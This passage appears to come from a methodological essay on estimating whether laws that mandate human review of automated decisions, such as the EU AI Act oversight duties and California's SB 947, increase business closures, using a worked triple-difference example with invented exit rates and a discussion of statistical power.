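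This law leaves many competitors exempt, because a Californian software company sells to the same customers as one in Texas. But it affects very little of what a firm does. Suppose a company of 200 people disciplines or dismisses 20 of them a year and spends two hours corroborating each decision. The total is 40 hours, or one week's work for one employee. We should not expect so little work to change the company's chances of survival by an amount detectable in a register, and a null result would not be evidence about firms that must review every loan.

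The EU's AI Act reaches further. It requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems effectively while they are in use (EU AI Act, *Article 14*). An organization that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier moved them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*) and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety rules cover.

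A study that used the original date would test for the effects of a duty that had not yet begun. The date is still useful as a placebo test. If exits among users of high-risk AI jumped in August 2026, the duty couldn't be the reason, though firms that had prepared for it might already have been paying for the extra staff. When the duties start, they will bind every EU firm that uses AI for the same listed purpose, so comparing Europe with other places will mostly measure the cost those firms share. The eight months between the two starting dates allow a comparison within Europe, but few firms are likely to fail because of oversight costs in that time.

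### Borrowing a method from restaurants and apps

Researchers have used other kinds of law to study why businesses close, and their designs would also work for laws on human review. In *Survival of the Fittest* (2017), Dara Lee Luca and Michael Luca studied restaurants in the San Francisco Bay Area, where cities raised their minimum wages at different times. They estimated that a $1 increase made a restaurant with the median customer rating, 3.5 stars out of 5, about 14% more likely to close, but had no discernible effect on five-star restaurants.

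A 14% increase in a yearly hazard of 8% is about 1.1 percentage points. An average across all restaurants would have hidden where the closures occurred. A study of compulsory review should likewise group firms by their credit rating or profit before the law, because the added cost may close only those already near failure. However, a city's minimum wage applies to all its restaurants, so this design also measures the cost of a shared rule.

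*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. It estimates that the EU's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, led about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps then fell by half. An app can leave while its developer stays in business, so these exits are not firm closures. The fall in new apps matters for studies of oversight because a review duty might also mostly deter start-ups. A hazard model of existing firms would then show no effect, even while the industry slowly changed.

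### A triple difference

Laws that require human review should affect highly automated firms most, because firms whose staff already make the decisions have little to change. A triple difference uses this by calculating how much the gap in exit rates between highly automated and other firms changed in states with the law, then subtracting the change in that gap in other states. The exit rates below are invented.

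| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered states, highly automated firms | 6.0% | 7.0% | +1.0 |
| Covered states, other firms | 8.0% | 7.5% | −0.5 |
| Other states, highly automated firms | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0 |
| Other states, other firms | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0 |

$$\big[(7-6)-(7.5-8)\big]-\big[(6-6)-(8-8)\big] = 1.5$$

The estimate of 1.5 percentage points depends on the assumption that, without the law, the gap would have changed equally in both sets of states. Researchers can partly check this by seeing whether the gaps in the two sets moved in parallel for several years before the law.

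The 1.5-point result combines a 1-point rise in the exit rate of highly automated firms with a half-point fall among other firms, so it doesn't by itself show that the law raised exit among highly automated firms by 1.5 points. The law's effect depends on why the other firms did better. Suppose the covered states have 1,000 firms of each kind. The less automated firms may have taken customers from rivals that now had to pay for reviewers. In that case, the law caused ten extra exits among highly automated firms and prevented five among the others, a net increase of five. Or the local economy may have improved and lowered everyone's exit rate by half a point. Then the highly automated firms would have had 55 exits without the law, and the law caused 15 more. Both explanations produce the 1.5-point result, but the second implies three times as many net extra exits as the first.

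Evidence from outside the table can help distinguish these explanations. If customers switched, the improvement should be concentrated among firms that compete directly with automated ones. If the economy improved, a local industry that uses hardly any AI should have improved too.

The estimated effect also depends on whether a better economy lowers all firms' hazards by the same number of points or by the same proportion. The hazard of the highly automated firms rose from 6% to 7%, while that of the others fell from 8% to 7.5%. If the economy lowers hazards by the same proportion, the highly automated firms would have had a hazard of about 5.6% without the law (6% × 7.5/8). The law's effect is then an increase of about 1.4 points, or a factor of about 1.24.

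The ratio of 1.24 isn't comparable to 1.25, the smallest harm that matters for the claim, because the two refer to different comparisons. The threshold is for firms with heavy and light oversight at the same degree of automation, while the triple difference compares automated firms that a law binds with less automated firms that it hardly affects. A triple difference of 1.24 would support the view that compulsory checks hurt automated firms relative to less automated ones, but it wouldn't show that a firm that voluntarily keeps its checks loses to an equally automated firm that drops them. If firms in all the states sell to the same customers, comparing only the highly automated firms in covered and other states comes closer to testing that, and gives 1 point.

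### What could be wrong with the 1.5 points

Firms usually know about a law before it takes effect. Oregon's House of Representatives voted for the petrol repeal nine months before it took effect. Californian employers will have had nine months between the signing of SB 947 and its start. They also had a longer informal warning, because the governor vetoed a broader bill in October 2025 and its author immediately promised another (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). In the invented example, suppose highly automated firms in covered states normally had a hazard of 5.2%, but it rose to 6% in the last year before the law because some owners closed early to avoid hiring reviewers. The law then raised their hazard by 1.8 points from its normal level instead of 1, and the triple difference should be 2.3. Ending the "before" period when the bill first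 looked likely to pass would avoid this error. The months between that point and the start of the law need a separate estimate.

Firms that move to another state can be miscounted as exits. If 10 of the 70 highly automated firms that disappeared from the covered states' registers had only moved, the true exit rate is 6% and the estimate falls from 1.5 points to 0.5. Researchers should assign each firm to the state where it operated before the bill and follow it in a national register. An insurer generally couldn't avoid a state's law by moving its head office, because the law applies to the policies it sells in that state. It could stop selling there instead, which researchers should count as a separate outcome.

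Firms can also move between the groups. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 highly automated firms switch off their software to escape the duty, as the Vons shops did with their self-checkouts, and none of those 200 fails. If the researcher reclassifies them, the highly automated group has 70 exits among 800 firms, or 8.75%, and the other group has 75 among 1,200, or 6.25%. The triple difference becomes 4.5 points, three times the original figure, although the same firms failed. The researcher therefore has to classify each firm by its level of automation before the law.

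Weak compliance makes the estimate hard to interpret, and some existing laws do little to prevent it. Under Rhode Island's checkout law, a first violation brings only a written warning, and later fines can't exceed $500 a day. Employers may also doubt that a law will last. A December 2025 presidential order told the US attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, although neither the order nor the later proposals are statutes. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 general AI law with a weaker one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

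Suppose audits with planted errors show that the law raised the share of highly automated firms with heavy exercised oversight from 30% to 50%, and changed nothing at the other firms. Dividing the 1.5-point rise in the hazard by 0.20 gives a rise of 7.5 points for each firm that changed its practice. Since these firms started with a hazard of about 6%, compulsory review would have more than doubled their risk of failure. An effect that large should make the researcher suspect another cause, such as legal fees or fines, whose effect the division wrongly attributes to reviewing. If the audits found no change in exercised oversight, the 1.5 points couldn't be an effect of oversight.

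A triple difference removes the effect of another reform only if that reform raises exit by the same number of percentage points at more and less automated firms, and many reforms don't. A rise in the minimum wage would probably hurt less automated firms more, because they employ more people for the same sales, which would make the review law look less harmful than it is. Arizona passed its clinician-review law in 2025, and in January 2026 a federal pilot that uses private technology companies in Medicare claim decisions began there and in five other states, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Can AI replace doctors* (2026). Long Beach passed its checkout ordinance in response to a 16% rise in petty theft, according to Kiosk Marketplace's *Long Beach mandates staffing for self-checkout stations* (2025), and theft might close shops whatever the staffing rules are.

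Long Beach also shows why researchers shouldn't rely on the reasons companies give for closing shops. In 2021 the supermarket owner Kroger said it would close two shops in the city and blamed an order to pay grocery workers an extra $4 an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ralphs and Food 4 Less set to close in Long Beach* (2021). The shops may already have been unprofitable. If a company blamed the checkout rule for a similar closure, researchers would need to compare the shop with similar ones elsewhere to tell whether the required supervision was responsible.

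Three California laws will overlap in 2027. Six months before SB 947 begins, one of the other two will restrict AI surveillance of workers, and the other will require more detail in notices of mass layoffs caused by automation. Employers must state in these notices which jobs a machine is replacing and what technology they are using, and the state will publish summaries, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The overlap complicates a study of SB 947, but the notices could also give researchers a dated public record of automation at particular firms.

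Finally, the number of covered states limits how much any study can establish. Suppose the gap in exit rates between the two kinds of firm drifts in every state for local reasons, and its change from one period to the next has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. With three covered states and 40 others, the standard error is

$$1.4\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{40}} \approx 0.84$$

so an estimate of 1.5 points is not statistically significant, even if each state contains a million firms. With 12 covered states and 38 others the standard error is about 0.46, and the estimate is clearly distinguishable from zero. A regression that treats every firm as an independent observation ignores the drift and would report far too much certainty.

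A permutation test is a useful check when few states have the law. The researcher pretends that other states passed it, repeats the calculation for many combinations of states, and counts how often the result is at least as large as the real one. If only one of 20 states has the law, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 5%, however large the effect.

The study also needs a large number of firms. With 1,000 firm-years in each of the table's eight cells, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval from about −3 to 6 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-point effect, the study would need about 18,300 firm-years per cell, or 146,000 in total. More than a dozen states now have rules on AI in insurance decisions, so a study of insurers may soon have enough states, but it will never have enough insurers. There are plenty of grocery shops, but only three cities so far have required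 them to have staff at self-checkout machines.
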